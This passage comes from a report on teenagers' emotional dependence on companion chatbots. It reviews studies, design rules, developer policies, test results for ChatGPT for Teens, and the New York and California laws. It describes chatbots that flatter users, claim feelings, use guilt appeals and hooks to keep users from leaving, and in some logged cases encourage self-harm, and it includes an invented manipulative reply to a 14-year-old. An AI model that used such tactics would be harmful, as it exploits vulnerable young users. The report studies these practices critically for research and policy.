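| Talk to the chatbot nightly | 100 | 80 | 56% |
| Don't | 100 | 720 | 12% |

A survey would find that nightly users were more than four times as likely as other people to be lonely, even though the chatbot had no effect, because lonely people were more likely to become nightly users (a selection effect). If the chatbot instead helped 20 of the 100 lonely users stop being lonely, the share of nightly users who were lonely would fall to 44%. That is still far above the 12% among other people, so even a helpful chatbot would look harmful.

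A related problem is reverse causation, in which the supposed effect comes first. If the girl falls out with Maya in March, she may be lonelier by April and talking to the chatbot twice as much by May. A survey in May would record both her loneliness and her heavy use, but not which came first. Asking her about both in February and again in May would only partly help, because the argument in March could have caused both changes.

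Adolescents who use chatbots for comfort seem to differ from others before they start. Kim and colleagues found that those who liked the more affectionate chatbot were more stressed and had worse family relationships. *Anxiety, emotional abuse, and physical activity as correlates of AI-related affective dependence*, a survey of adolescents, found stronger dependence among those who had experienced emotional abuse, which a chatbot is unlikely to have caused. Chatbots could still do harm, and if the loneliest teenagers use them most, even a small harm would fall on the people least able to bear it.

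### Following people for a year

Longitudinal studies question the same people more than once, which gives some idea of whether chatbot use came before or after problems such as loneliness. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. When people used chatbots socially more than before, they later reported feeling more isolated. This result came from a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, feeling disconnected predicted more chatbot use later, but chatbot use did not predict a loss of connection.

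Loneliness may therefore lead to chatbot use, which may in turn make loneliness slightly worse. The evidence that loneliness leads to chatbot use is stronger because it comes from the better measure. The researchers urge caution because they had not specified these exploratory analyses in advance.

In *Living with AI Companions*, a study of Character.AI users, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) draw stronger conclusions than their evidence supports. They surveyed 1,182 people and reached 439 of them again about a year later, when 108 of the 439 had stopped using the app. People who had used it intensively at the start tended to use it more for companionship and confide in it more a year later, which is consistent with use deepening over time. Those who were heavily engaged at the second survey also saw less of other people in person and had lower wellbeing.

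The paper's subtitle says that sustained companionship "predicts" lower wellbeing through lower human interaction. But use at the start did not directly predict wellbeing a year later, once the researchers accounted for earlier wellbeing and later use. The link was indirect, through later use, which they measured in the same survey as later wellbeing and time with people. Something else, such as friends moving away, could therefore have led someone to report little company, heavy use and low spirits all at once. The indirect links were also tiny, at 0.02 or 0.03 on a scale where 1 would be a perfect relationship.

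Longitudinal studies of adolescents are rare. Nagata and colleagues describe one from China, in which anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict worse mental health. Distressed adolescents used AI to escape and to feel connected, which explained the link between distress and later dependence. The result counts against the idea that dependence generally makes teenagers depressed. But the study measured dependence on AI broadly, so its overall results might not show a harm confined to teenagers who use companion chatbots.

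### What teenagers describe

Surveys rarely cover what dependence is like. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives*, a 2025 study by researchers at Drexel University, analysed 318 posts on a forum about Character.AI, all by users who gave their age as 13 to 17. Many had started using chatbots for support or creative play and then become strongly attached. They described losing sleep, falling behind at school and drifting away from friends. Some felt distressed when they stopped, needed more and more time with the chatbot, or quit and went back.

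These signs separate dependence from heavy use, and the posts are the most direct evidence that some teenagers have them. The researchers compared the accounts with the standard features of behavioural addiction, but posts cannot establish a diagnosis, and teenagers also use "addicted" loosely. The posts suggest that some teenagers stopped after noticing the harm, some when they became busier offline, and some because they disliked changes to the platform.

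In a much larger follow-up study, *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, the same group (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) narrowed 895,600 posts from 260 Reddit communities to 3,930, from which they took 17,053 quotations. Teenagers wrote that companions comforted them, let them try out identities and helped them rehearse difficult conversations. They also described attachment they couldn't control, neglected schoolwork and grief when a service changed or went down. Knowing that the companion was artificial did not prevent guilt or a sense of obligation. This supports the suspicion that guilt appeals work better in long relationships than they did after 15 minutes with Jessie.

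Although this study covers more posts, it is no better a guide to how common dependence is. The researchers' search gave extra weight to posts that combined attachment with distress or social problems, and they instructed the model that extracted quotations to look for dependence. A teenager who chats for 20 minutes and then goes to football practice has little reason to post about it, and the search would probably have missed her post if she had. The posters' ages are also less certain than in the first study, because a language model inferred them from clues such as references to teachers and exams. When the researchers checked 1,000 posts, they agreed with about 95% of the model's teenager labels but found that it had missed about a quarter of the teenagers' posts.

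### Nineteen people who came to harm

Moore and colleagues, a group led from Stanford, studied the conversations themselves, which the Reddit studies did not have. They analysed 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who reported that chatbots had harmed them psychologically, many of whom came from a support group. Most of the chats whose model they could identify were with GPT-4o. The researchers kept only logs that showed signs of delusion, such as users believing they had discovered faster-than-light travel. Four of the 19 gave their ages, which ranged from 30 to 55, so the study offers no direct evidence about teenagers.

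A language model labelled the messages, and the researchers checked a sample. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic by the researchers' definition, which included merely summarizing what the user had written. More tellingly, 37.5% attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas. In 21.2%, the chatbot implied that it had feelings or was conscious. Conversations continued for more than twice as long, on average, after a message in which either side expressed romantic interest as after other messages.

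The researchers acknowledge that this last figure could mean either that romance kept people talking or that people became romantic in conversations they were already absorbed in. When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it too within its next few messages, so it at least went along with the attachment. The chatbots also handled crises unevenly. After users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56% of cases, and encouraged or assisted it in about 10%.

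In the logs, praise, claims of feeling and long conversations can occur together in cases that end badly. The study had no comparison group, so it can't establish whether this combination is dangerous for most people. Millions of users may have received similar flattery without being harmed. Comparing the 19 users with equally heavy users who came to no harm would be more informative, but only companies have the logs needed to do that. Moore and colleagues want companies to share anonymized records of harm, including borderline cases, with independent researchers.

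### A trial that could settle more of it

Researchers could extend the trial suggested earlier, of an app that accepts the first goodbye, to test for dependence and harm. They would again recruit teenagers who already use a companion chatbot, but would randomly assign them to three groups. The first would keep using their app as before. The second would use a version of the same app that was still warm but never claimed to have feelings, flattered them or resisted a goodbye. The third would give up the app and get help joining a club or a supervised peer-texting scheme, since the Canadian trial suggests that what replaces a chatbot matters.

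Comparing the altered app with the original would show how much harm the tactics and the claims of feeling cause. Comparing the altered app with the third group would show whether regularly talking to even a well-behaved chatbot in the evening harms teenagers. Opposite predictions about this second comparison follow from the first and second views on chatbots.

The trial should last a school year, with a further check six months later. A month is long enough for novelty to wear off but too short for a friendship to lapse. The timing of the questions also matters, because someone who gives up a companion might feel worse in the first week and better by the third month. Researchers should track sleep with wristbands, school attendance through records, and time with friends through short daily questions. They should also measure loneliness, depression and failed attempts to cut down. Halfway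 through, everyone still using the app could take a week's break, which would reveal dependence more reliably than a questionnaire.

Detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between two groups takes about 1,600 people in each. If 30% dropped out, a trial with three groups would need to enrol nearly 7,000 teenagers. If the app contributed to one suicide a year among every 100,000 users, a trial of this size would most likely record none, so researchers would have to look for the rarest harms in incident reports and companies' own logs.

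## Design rules meant to prevent emotional dependence

Companies are changing their chatbots for young people without waiting for a trial like that. Their rules restrict what a chatbot may write, when a young person can use it, what the company may train it to do, or who gets the adult version. Most of these rules also deprive the young people they protect of some benefit.

### Rules for what the chatbot writes

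A chatbot could accept every goodbye at once, with a short reply that asks and offers nothing. This would rule out guilt appeals, teasers and false urgency when a user is trying to leave. The company would lose some of users' time in the app, but users would lose little because they can reopen the chat at any time. The rule needs one exception. If a girl who has been writing about suicide types "goodbye, thanks for everything", the chatbot should ask whether she is safe and give her the number of a crisis line, even though this delays her leaving.

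A ban on claiming feelings or needs removes the reason for guilt, because users don't have to comfort a chatbot that never says it is lonely. But the adolescents in Kim and colleagues' experiment preferred the chatbot that said "I care" to the one that disclaimed feelings. *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships*, an essay on OpenAI's approach, points out that a chatbot's steady attention can feel like companionship to someone who is lonely or upset, and that this is a real need. A very strict ban would also forbid ordinary politeness, such as "I'm sorry to hear that". A more sensible rule would forbid statements that give the user a reason to look after the chatbot, such as "I missed you", but allow polite phrases.

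Chatbots can avoid flattery by matching praise to the quality of the work, but applying this rule too strictly can discourage a beginner who needed to hear that one line was good. The company may also lose users, since a girl who wants to hear that her poem is perfect can take it to another app.

Encouraging young users to talk to people they trust works against secrecy and isolation. The trusted person won't always be a parent. If a young user reads "talk to an adult you trust" whenever she mentions a bad day, she will soon skip it, even when she needs it. A suggestion is more useful if it names someone she has mentioned and gives a reason to talk to that person.

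### A manipulative reply, rewritten

If the 14-year-old tells the chatbot that her friends think she talks to it too much, a manipulative chatbot might reply, "That really hurts. They don't know what we have. You're deeper than any of them, and after what Maya did, I'd be careful who you trust. Stay a while and I'll tell you what I've noticed about your friends."

The reply contains a guilt appeal, excessive praise, a fear appeal and a hook. Deleting them would leave almost nothing, so a warm version needs different material:

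"That can't have been easy to hear. They may be saying it because they miss you. If you've been staying up late to chat here, or skipping lunch with them, they could have a point, and you could try a few evenings off to see how it feels. You found a fair way to word your apology to Maya this week, so maybe you could start by saying it to her. If taking a break is hard, it might help to tell your mum or the school counsellor. You don't need to reply tonight."

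The warmth now comes from attention to her situation instead of from the chatbot's supposed feelings. The praise is for something she did, and she can judge whether she deserves it. The chatbot offers a kinder explanation of her friends' behaviour but writes "may", because it has never met them and they could be bullying her. It also suggests a way to find out whether she depends on it. The last sentence lets her put the phone down without being rude.

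This version is longer and less exciting than the original. Some teenagers would find it preachy, and a shorter one might work better for them. The company also loses several evenings of her use, which is a reason to doubt that a model trained to lengthen sessions would produce it.

### Rules for the product around the chatbot

A chatbot that forgets personal matters can't use Maya to frighten the girl, but it also can't remind her of the apology, and she would have to explain the whole argument again each time. Forgetting may do little to reduce attachment, since Kirk and colleagues found that access to earlier conversations made little difference to it.

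A chatbot's memory can also protect a child. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on a new model, describes a safeguard that combines warning signs from separate conversations. Ten messages about skipping dinner in a month may point to a problem that a single message would not. A company could keep such signs for safety checks and prevent the chatbot from using them in casual conversation, though it would still store sensitive information about a child.

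Break reminders give users a chance to notice the time. They are easy to dismiss, so they cause little inconvenience, but they probably don't help much when someone is already absorbed. Quiet hours, when the app doesn't work at all, are much stronger. If the girl's parents had set them to begin at eleven, the chatbot's replies couldn't have kept her typing at 11:15. But a frightened teenager may open the app at 2 a.m. because everyone else is asleep, so the locked screen should at least show a crisis line.

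Developers could also stop rewarding replies during training for lengthening sessions or bringing users back, though this wouldn't remove pleading that a model has picked up from novels. Training on user ratings can still favour longer sessions, because users may give a thumbs-up to the same replies that keep them chatting. Some long sessions are also good for the user, such as an hour of chemistry revision. This rule is the hardest to check because outsiders can't see what a company rewards.

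Rules that apply only to minors depend on age assurance, which means finding out or estimating whether a user is a minor. A child can easily type a false date of birth. Identity documents are more reliable, but adults have to hand them over too. A company can instead estimate age by analysing how people use the product, but it will mistake some minors for adults and some adults for minors. For example, if 100 of 1,000 users are minors, a system that recognizes 90% of the minors but mistakes 5% of the adults for minors would give the teenage version to 90 minors and 45 adults, and leave 10 minors with the adult version. To catch those 10, the company would have to misjudge more adults. Rules for all users, as JCOTS recommends, avoid this trade-off but restrict adults who may want an affectionate companion.

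### What developers have promised

In December 2025, OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17 to its Model Spec, a public document describing how it intends its models to behave. *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) lists four commitments, beginning with "Put teen safety first, even when it may conflict with other goals". The others are to encourage offline relationships, to treat teenagers neither condescendingly nor as adults, and to set clear expectations.

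OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) places the under-18 principles among the hard rules, which users and developers cannot override. It also describes a commitment to optimize replies for users' benefit, not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". This is close to a promise not to reward time spent, but OpenAI decides which time is beneficial. Avoiding sycophancy is only a default, and users can override many defaults, so a teenager who asks for only compliments might get them.

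On 18 August 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections and study tools that it switches on for accounts it knows or estimates to belong to 13-to-17-year-olds. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the chatbot must not use romantic language, "encourage emotional dependence, or imply that it has feelings or ...". The product also has break reminders, and parents who link their account to their child's can set quiet hours and receive alerts about some dangerous conversations. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens and will auto-enrol under-18s* also reports that the model shouldn't call itself a friend. Allison Mishkin, OpenAI's head of child development, told Fortune (2026) that the company had looked for cues "that might make a teenager kind of develop a relationship to it".

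The detailed rules are narrower than the announcement. Under them, the model should "take extra care not to initiate relational framing" and should not suggest that it has personal feelings for the young user. A chatbot can still return a teenager's affection without initiating relational framing, or name a favourite colour without claiming to have feelings for her. The announcement contains no rule about goodbyes or excessive praise.

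Anthropic relies more on its model's judgement. *Claude's Constitution*, which the company published in January 2026, grants that clear rules "make violations easier to identify" but argues that they also have costs. It still says that Claude should not exploit psychological weaknesses, and should appeal to emotion only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. If Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, Anthropic thinks something has probably gone wrong. The hook clearly fails this test, because it would stop working if the chatbot admitted that its only purpose was to keep the user from leaving.

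Anthropic judges a person's reliance on Claude by whether the person would endorse it on reflection. This standard is reasonable for an adult but harder to apply to a 13-year-old, who may see her habits quite differently in two years. Claude may give emotional support, but should also help the person find support elsewhere. Anthropic allows only adults to use its own app, and its constitution for Claude gives only brief guidance on minors. Claude should adjust its answers if there are signs that a user is a minor.

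Character.AI went furthest by announcing in October 2025 that users under 18 would lose "open-ended chat" with its characters by 25 November. Until then, it limited them to two hours of chat a day and planned to reduce the limit gradually. Teenagers could still use the characters to make things such as videos and stories. The ban addresses every manipulative tactic at once because the tactics all depend on chat. It also takes away the comfort and the practice for difficult conversations that some teenagers valued, and it ends the relationship for those who were attached to a character. The gradual limit may have softened the loss. The ban's effectiveness depends on the age checks, because a 15-year-old who passes for an adult can still chat with the characters.

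### How ChatGPT for Teens did in tests

On 7 October 2026, Common Sense Media's research institute gave ChatGPT its worst rating, "Unacceptable Risk", for everyone under 18 and called on OpenAI to keep teenagers off it until it was safe. For the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), testers sent more than 4,000 prompts, about half before the teenage version launched in August and half after. Most of the accounts were set to ages from 13 to 17. The testers used the same prompts in both rounds to see what the teenage version had changed, though OpenAI may also have changed the underlying model between July and September.

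The rating reflects ChatGPT's handling of crises more than its handling of dependence. Three psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of the 390 mental health prompts called for a crisis line, a professional or some other medical help. After the launch, ChatGPT suggested at least one of these in 74% of those cases, far below the 95% that the Youth AI Safety Institute requires for the most serious dangers. The rate before the launch was 77%, so the drop could be due to chance. Mentions of a crisis line fell more clearly, from 33% to 23%. ChatGPT got a milder rating of "High risk" on support for human connection, the category that includes dependence.

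To test for dependence, the Youth AI Safety Institute sent 168 prompts about friendship, romance and growing up from accounts with stated ages of 13 and 17. ChatGPT reliably refused explicit romantic and sexual role-play. Otherwise, most of its answers were practically the same as before the launch. Asked for its favourite colour, it answered "Probably deep blue". When a tester asked to talk all night, it agreed but mentioned that sleep is important. It played along as a partner when a tester asked "Are you cheating on me?"

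One prompt closely resembled the rewritten example. When a tester wrote that friends thought they talked to ChatGPT too much, ChatGPT took the concern seriously but added, "You don't have to stop talking to me." That is true and far milder than the invented reply, but it reassures the user about keeping the chatbot when the question was whether to see more of the friends. The testers noticed that ChatGPT reliably mentioned a trusted adult when a danger came from another person, but rarely did so when the problem was the teenager's attachment to ChatGPT.

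The testers quote and describe answers but don't report how many of the 168 broke the rules. Some of their examples are also debatable. They object to "I'm glad you told me" and "that sounds upsetting" because such phrases imply feelings, and they want OpenAI to remove language that suggests feelings or constant availability. This standard would be severe. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), a sample answer to someone who prefers AI to people begins by saying how glad the chatbot is that they enjoy talking with it. It adds "I can be here anytime", but also tells the user that they deserve connection with others. OpenAI wrote this answer for users in general, as a model of how to discourage reliance, yet it would fail the standard the testers want for teenagers.

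The tests also showed a possible drawback of discouraging long conversations. Before the launch, nearly all the replies to the 201 crisis prompts contained a question, usually a safety check such as whether the user felt faint. Afterwards, only 13% did. OpenAI may have discouraged questions to keep ChatGPT from prolonging conversations, but the tests can't establish the reason. ChatGPT still sometimes invited users to continue. It told a tester simulating psychosis, "You can keep talking with me about what you're noticing." In another such conversation, it interrupted to ask which of two replies the user preferred. User ratings helped make GPT-4o so flattering in 2025, and OpenAI uses teenagers' chats for training unless they or their parents opt out.

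The time limits worked unevenly. In nearly 2,000 prompts after the launch, testers saw two break reminders, both in single chats of more than 150 messages. They saw none in three-hour sessions split into several chats. The quiet hours did lock the app, but a teenager could unlock it by changing the time zone on her phone.

The age estimates also failed to catch testers who posed as children on accounts with a stated age of 19. They sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days, discussed middle school and said they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged their age in its replies but never switched the accounts to the teenage version. According to *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026), OpenAI said that it deliberately uses several signals and can take up to two weeks to decide, with weaker protections in the meantime. The test was therefore too short to show that the system never works. But leaving a self-declared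 13-year-old on the adult version for a week is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's December 2025 promise that if it was unsure of someone's age, "we'll default to an U18 experience".

OpenAI disputes the assessment as a whole, saying that the testing does not reflect how the safeguards work in practice. The testers received no parental alerts on more than a dozen new accounts, even after up to an hour of explicit talk about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. OpenAI says much of the alert testing took place before the accounts had finished linking. The testers reply that some of the accounts had been linked for longer than the three hours OpenAI says is necessary. OpenAI also told Fried that its own larger data showed an increase in how often under-18s saw crisis lines. That could be true even if the testers' figures are right, because real teenagers send a different mix of messages. OpenAI's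 reported replies do not address the friend-like answers, apart from its general objection to the testing.

Common Sense Media campaigns for laws against such products but also takes money from OpenAI and other technology companies, including some whose products it rates, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026).

Teenagers can make the chatbot friendlier, warmer and more enthusiastic, a setting that could undo some of the rules and that the assessment did not cover. Torney and Radesky showed this at the launch in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*. They worry that a warm, personalized voice may affect a teenager emotionally whatever the chatbot says about its feelings. Kirk and colleagues' trial gives this worry some support, since adults were most attached to a moderately friendly model. Testers could send the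 same 168 prompts with warmth at its lowest and highest and compare how often the chatbot claims feelings or encourages the user to stay.

### What benchmarks measure

*SpecEval* (2025) evaluates models against their own developers' written rules. This requires rules specific enough for a grader to recognize a violation, and the phrase "encourage emotional dependence" leaves a good deal to interpretation.

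In October 2025, OpenAI reported that in its own tests an updated GPT-5 gave acceptable replies in 97% of more than 1,000 difficult conversations that suggested emotional reliance, compared with 50% for the previous version. The scoring was automated, and the test covered users in general. When clinicians rated replies to sensitive conversations, they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. The 97% therefore shows how closely the model follows OpenAI's definition of an acceptable reply, which some experts may not share. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six categories of OpenAI's tests for under-18s, including emotional reliance. These tests use deliberately hard cases, so the scores don't show how often a typical teenager would get a bad reply.

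These improvements are compatible with the Youth AI Safety Institute's finding that answers barely changed. OpenAI's reliance tests focus on people who seem to be giving up relationships or obligations for the chatbot, while many of the institute's 168 prompts were small talk. A model could get better at telling an isolated user to call a friend and still claim personal tastes, such as liking blue, in casual conversation.

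Outside researchers have found more to criticize. DarkBench, which Esben Kran and colleagues published in 2025, used 660 prompts to test 14 models for six kinds of manipulative design, including flattery and attempts to build a friendship that keeps users coming back. On average, the models showed the behaviour being tested in 48% of conversations. INTIMA, published the same year by researchers at the AI company Hugging Face, tested four models with 368 prompts based on what people write about their AI companions. All four encouraged companionship much more often than they set boundaries. Developers have since replaced most of these models, and neither benchmark focused on teenagers.

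A developer can also train a model on prompts like those in a public benchmark, which would raise its score without necessarily changing how it treats young users in real conversations. Independent testers would do better to keep some of their prompts secret and replace them regularly.

### What 200 goodbyes can show

Suppose an auditor says goodbye to a chatbot 200 times and gets no manipulative reply, as happened with Flourish. The true rate may still not be zero. If the chatbot manipulates users in a proportion *p* of goodbyes, the chance of seeing none in 200 is:

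(1 − p)²⁰⁰

This chance is 5% when *p* is about 1.5%. At any higher rate, an audit of this size would find at least one manipulative reply more than 95% of the time. The result therefore rules out rates above 1.5% with 95% confidence, but not lower rates. For any large test with no failures, dividing three by the number of attempts gives almost the same answer. Here, that is three divided by 200, or 1.5%.

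For a teenager who says goodbye once a day, a rate of 1.5% would mean five or six manipulative replies a year. Most would probably do little harm, but one could come on a night when she is thinking of suicide. An auditor would need to test about 1,100 goodbyes without a failure to bring the upper limit down to one manipulative reply a year, and 3,000 to bring it down to one in 1,000 goodbyes. Even at that rate, a million teenagers who each said goodbye once a day could receive 1,000 manipulative replies a day.

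The same reasoning applies to the parental alerts. A system that sends an alert about a fifth of the time could plausibly send none in 13 conversations. That rate would still be poor, but it is different from never sending alerts.

All of this assumes that the test goodbyes resemble real ones. If the auditor uses one stock phrase after four friendly messages, the results of 3,000 attempts will be very precise but may not apply to other goodbyes. It would be better to vary the user's age, mood and wording, even if that means fewer repetitions of each.

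### Why long conversations need their own tests

A language model writes each reply as a continuation of the text before it, including its own earlier messages. After 200 affectionate messages, another one is likely, and the company's instructions are only a small part of the text the model is continuing. In Moore and colleagues' chat logs, chatbots similarly tended to return users' romantic interest. A test that starts a new chat for every prompt would miss this effect because it develops over many messages.

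Rare failures also become likely over many replies. If each reply had a 0.5% chance of being manipulative, a test of ten replies would have only a 5% chance of catching one, while an evening of 200 replies would have a 63% chance of including at least one.

The user changes as well. By the thirtieth evening, the girl has told the chatbot about Maya, her marks and her parents, and it can use these details in its replies. She may also care more about what it says. Her messages will differ from a new user's, so a model that responds well to new users may not respond well to her.

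OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations. That October, it reported that its latest models were more than 95% reliable in long conversations it had chosen as likely to cause failures. The accompanying chart covered requests for self-harm or suicide instructions, which a model should always refuse. Dependence is harder to test because a grader who reads each reply separately may find nothing wrong with any of them.

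A better test would simulate several weeks of conversation, with memory switched on, and save a copy of the conversation after 5, 50 and 300 messages. Testers would then send the same goodbye to each copy and compare the replies. They would need many different simulated teenagers, because 200 goodbyes at the end of one conversation would mainly show the effects of that conversation. Graders would also have to read whole conversations and count how often the chatbot encouraged the user to return and how often it encouraged them to see someone else.

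Simulated teenagers may be easier to please or less persistent than real ones. Teenagers who have stopped using a chatbot could donate their old conversations, with their parents' permission. Testers could replay these up to the point where the user tried to leave, then check how a new version of the model responds to the real goodbye.

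## What the law forbids and where it draws the line

From 1 January 2027, New York will ban chatbots from sending minors some of the replies that testers have been counting. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill, S9051B, on 28 October 2026, according to Levy's *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026), an Associated Press report. The State Senate's online copy of the state business code now lists it as Article 48. The text could still change, because the governor and legislature sometimes agree on amendments after she has signed a bill, as they did with the RAISE Act, a 2025 law on the most powerful AI models, according to JD Supra's *New York Laws “RAISE” the Bar in Addressing AI Safety*.

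### What New York bars

The law, the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), lists twelve kinds of "unsafe" feature. Several concern self-harm, drugs or sexual material. The seven below relate most directly to manipulation, and the examples are invented.

| What a chatbot may not do with a minor | Example |
|---|---|
| Suggest that it is human or alive, or has human emotions | "I was so lonely today." |
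| State or imply that it has a personal or professional relationship with the user, or authority over them | "As your best friend, I have to tell you this." |
| Present something as its own opinion, or make an emotional appeal, even if the user asks | "My favourite of your poems is the sad one." |
| Flatter the user or be sycophantic | "Nobody your age has ever written better." |
| Raise the user's feelings beyond a direct response to what they typed | "Forget the chemistry. How are you feeling about Maya?" |
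| Use health details or personal matters that the user disclosed more than 12 hours ago or in an earlier session | "Did Maya ever apologise?" |
| Encourage secrecy about the chats, isolation, or not seeking help from professionals or suitable adults | "Let's keep this between us." |

The state doesn't have to prove that anyone meant to manipulate a child or that the child was harmed. The line between manipulation and ordinary conversation therefore depends almost entirely on the law's wording.

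Under the rule on opinions, whether a reply is legal can depend on its phrasing. If the 14-year-old asks which verse of her poem is better, "I think the second verse is stronger" seems to break the law. "The second verse is stronger, because the images are more precise" probably doesn't, though it gives her the same advice.

### Which chatbots and which users

The law covers any generative AI system that converses in everyday language and gives "ongoing, adaptive responses", so it applies to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as well as companion apps such as Character.AI. The company that provides the chatbot to the user, called the operator, must comply even if another company built the model.

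The law exempts chatbots for customer service, chatbots for "efficiency improvements or research or technical assistance", and systems that a business uses internally. A chatbot qualifies for either of the first two exemptions only if that is its sole purpose and it can't respond on other topics. For example, a shop's chatbot that can only discuss parcel tracking would be exempt. It is less clear whether a maths tutor would be. Its maker could argue that it gives research or technical assistance, but the law doesn't mention education.

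A company may offer the barred features only if it has checked the user's age by an approved method and doesn't know the user to be a minor. Even a 50-year-old New Yorker will therefore get the restricted version until the company has checked her age. Until the attorney general's detailed rules on age checks apply, a company can't rely on a user's word that she is an adult, though it can accept her word that she is a minor. It must offer more than one method of checking, and at least one must either work without government identification or keep the user anonymous to the company.

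In one test of ChatGPT for Teens, testers posed as 13-year-olds on adult accounts. In New York, this default should have given them the restricted version from the first message.

A 15-year-old who fools the age check has less protection. The law defines a "covered minor" as a user the company actually knows is a minor, so the company would probably not be liable for what its chatbot writes to her. If she then mentions her ninth-grade homework to the chatbot, a court might have to decide whether that message gives the company actual knowledge that she is a minor.

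### Three replies

It seems lawful for a chatbot to tell a young user "Well done, that proof is correct" if the proof is correct. The law doesn't define flattery, but the word usually means insincere or excessive praise, and this reply is neither. If the proof were wrong, the same reply could be sycophancy. "I love this proof" would be riskier even if the proof were perfect, because it suggests that the chatbot has feelings.

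*New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026) relays a more difficult example from the Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection think tank. A chatbot tells a child, "I'm proud of you for telling me that." The forum thinks this could be either encouragement or banned flattery. The word "proud" may be the bigger problem, since pride is a human emotion.

"I'm sorry you had a bad day" is the least certain of the three. If the girl has complained about her day, the sentence responds directly to her, so the rule on unprompted emotional content shouldn't apply. But "I'm sorry" could suggest that the chatbot feels sorrow. A strict reading of the law would also forbid "Sorry, I can't open that file", which nobody takes to mean that the chatbot is sad. A court would probably consider how a teenager would understand the phrase. A cautious company might use "That sounds like a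 hard day" instead. If she hadn't mentioned her day, either version would probably break the law.

It seems clearly illegal for a chatbot to say "Don't leave me." The phrase is an emotional appeal, suggests that the chatbot would suffer, and implies a relationship, any one of which would be enough to make it illegal.

### Hooks and false deadlines

The text is much weaker on teasers, the tactic that kept people chatting longest in the farewell experiments. A line such as "Before you go, one more thing" doesn't claim feelings, imply a relationship or flatter the user. One clause covers engagement, but it bars only outputs that put engagement above the chatbot's safety guardrails. A company could argue that a teaser about a selfie doesn't override any guardrail. On that reading, it could comply by dropping guilt appeals and keeping teasers.

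The law may not forbid false urgency either, for the same reason. "We have to write your apology in the next ten minutes" is untrue, but the law's general rule against deceiving minors covers only deception about whether the chatbot is a machine without feelings. An appeal to fear about Maya might count as an "emotional appeal", though that phrase could cover only appeals on the chatbot's own behalf.

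The attorney general can close part of this gap. The law lets her add other design features that are "deceptive as to minors", and she could judge whether a feature is deceptive by its likely effect on "credulous and unthinking minors". An invented deadline would count as deceptive, as would a hook with nothing worth hearing after it, but an honest hook might still be legal.

### Forgetting after twelve hours

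The rule on personal matters would stop a chatbot from using last week's quarrel to frighten the girl tonight, but also from asking whether she made up with Maya. Brinsa reports another example from the Future of Privacy Forum, in which a child mentions a peanut allergy and asks the next day about a chocolate bar containing peanuts. The rule may prevent the chatbot from using what the child said about her allergy to warn her.

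The law restricts using such information but not storing it, and doesn't define a session. It has no exception for safety, so read literally, it could forbid OpenAI's safeguard of combining warning signs, such as skipped dinners, from separate conversations. An exception for warnings and crisis checks would solve most of this problem. There is also little evidence for the rule, since memory made little difference to attachment in Kirk and colleagues' trial with adults.

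New York's new law forbids chatbots from asking minors unprompted questions about their emotions. This raises a similar problem, because a chatbot should sometimes ask a suicidal user whether she is safe. An earlier New York law, in force since November 2025, requires companion chatbots to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services, according to Arnall Golden Gregory's *Nationwide Wave Ahead?* The new law leaves that duty in place, so a court would probably allow the question. The earlier law also defines companion chatbots partly by whether they ask unprompted questions about emotions.

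### What a violation could cost

The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 for each violation, as well as damages, repayment of profits and a court order to stop the violations. She can also ask a court to order the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it, and losing a model could hurt a developer far more than a fine.

The law is unclear about what counts as one violation. It forbids a company to "provide" an unsafe feature, and defines such a feature as one that produces a banned output "at any point" in a conversation. A court could count each feature, each user or each reply as a violation.

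The maximum penalty depends heavily on whether each guilt appeal counts as a violation or the faulty feature counts as one. Suppose 100,000 teenagers in New York each say goodbye to a chatbot once a day, and one goodbye in 1,000 gets a guilt appeal. If each of those 100 daily appeals is a violation, the maximum penalty grows by $2.5 million a day. If the feature is a single violation, the maximum is $25,000 in total, which is a trivial amount for a large company. Judges can set lower penalties, but a company deciding how cautious to be has to consider the maximum.

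### California and the "reasonable measures" states

California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, was among the first companion chatbot laws and the first with protections tailored to minors, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*. It regulates a chatbot's wording much less than New York's law does. Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws* explains that a company that knows a user is a minor must disclose that the chatbot is AI, remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and suggestions. These requirements don't prohibit a chatbot from begging a minor to stay.

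SB 243 lets injured people sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. According to Morrison Foerster, from July 2027 companies must also report to the state's suicide prevention office how often they used their crisis protocols. These counts could give researchers some of the evidence they lack.

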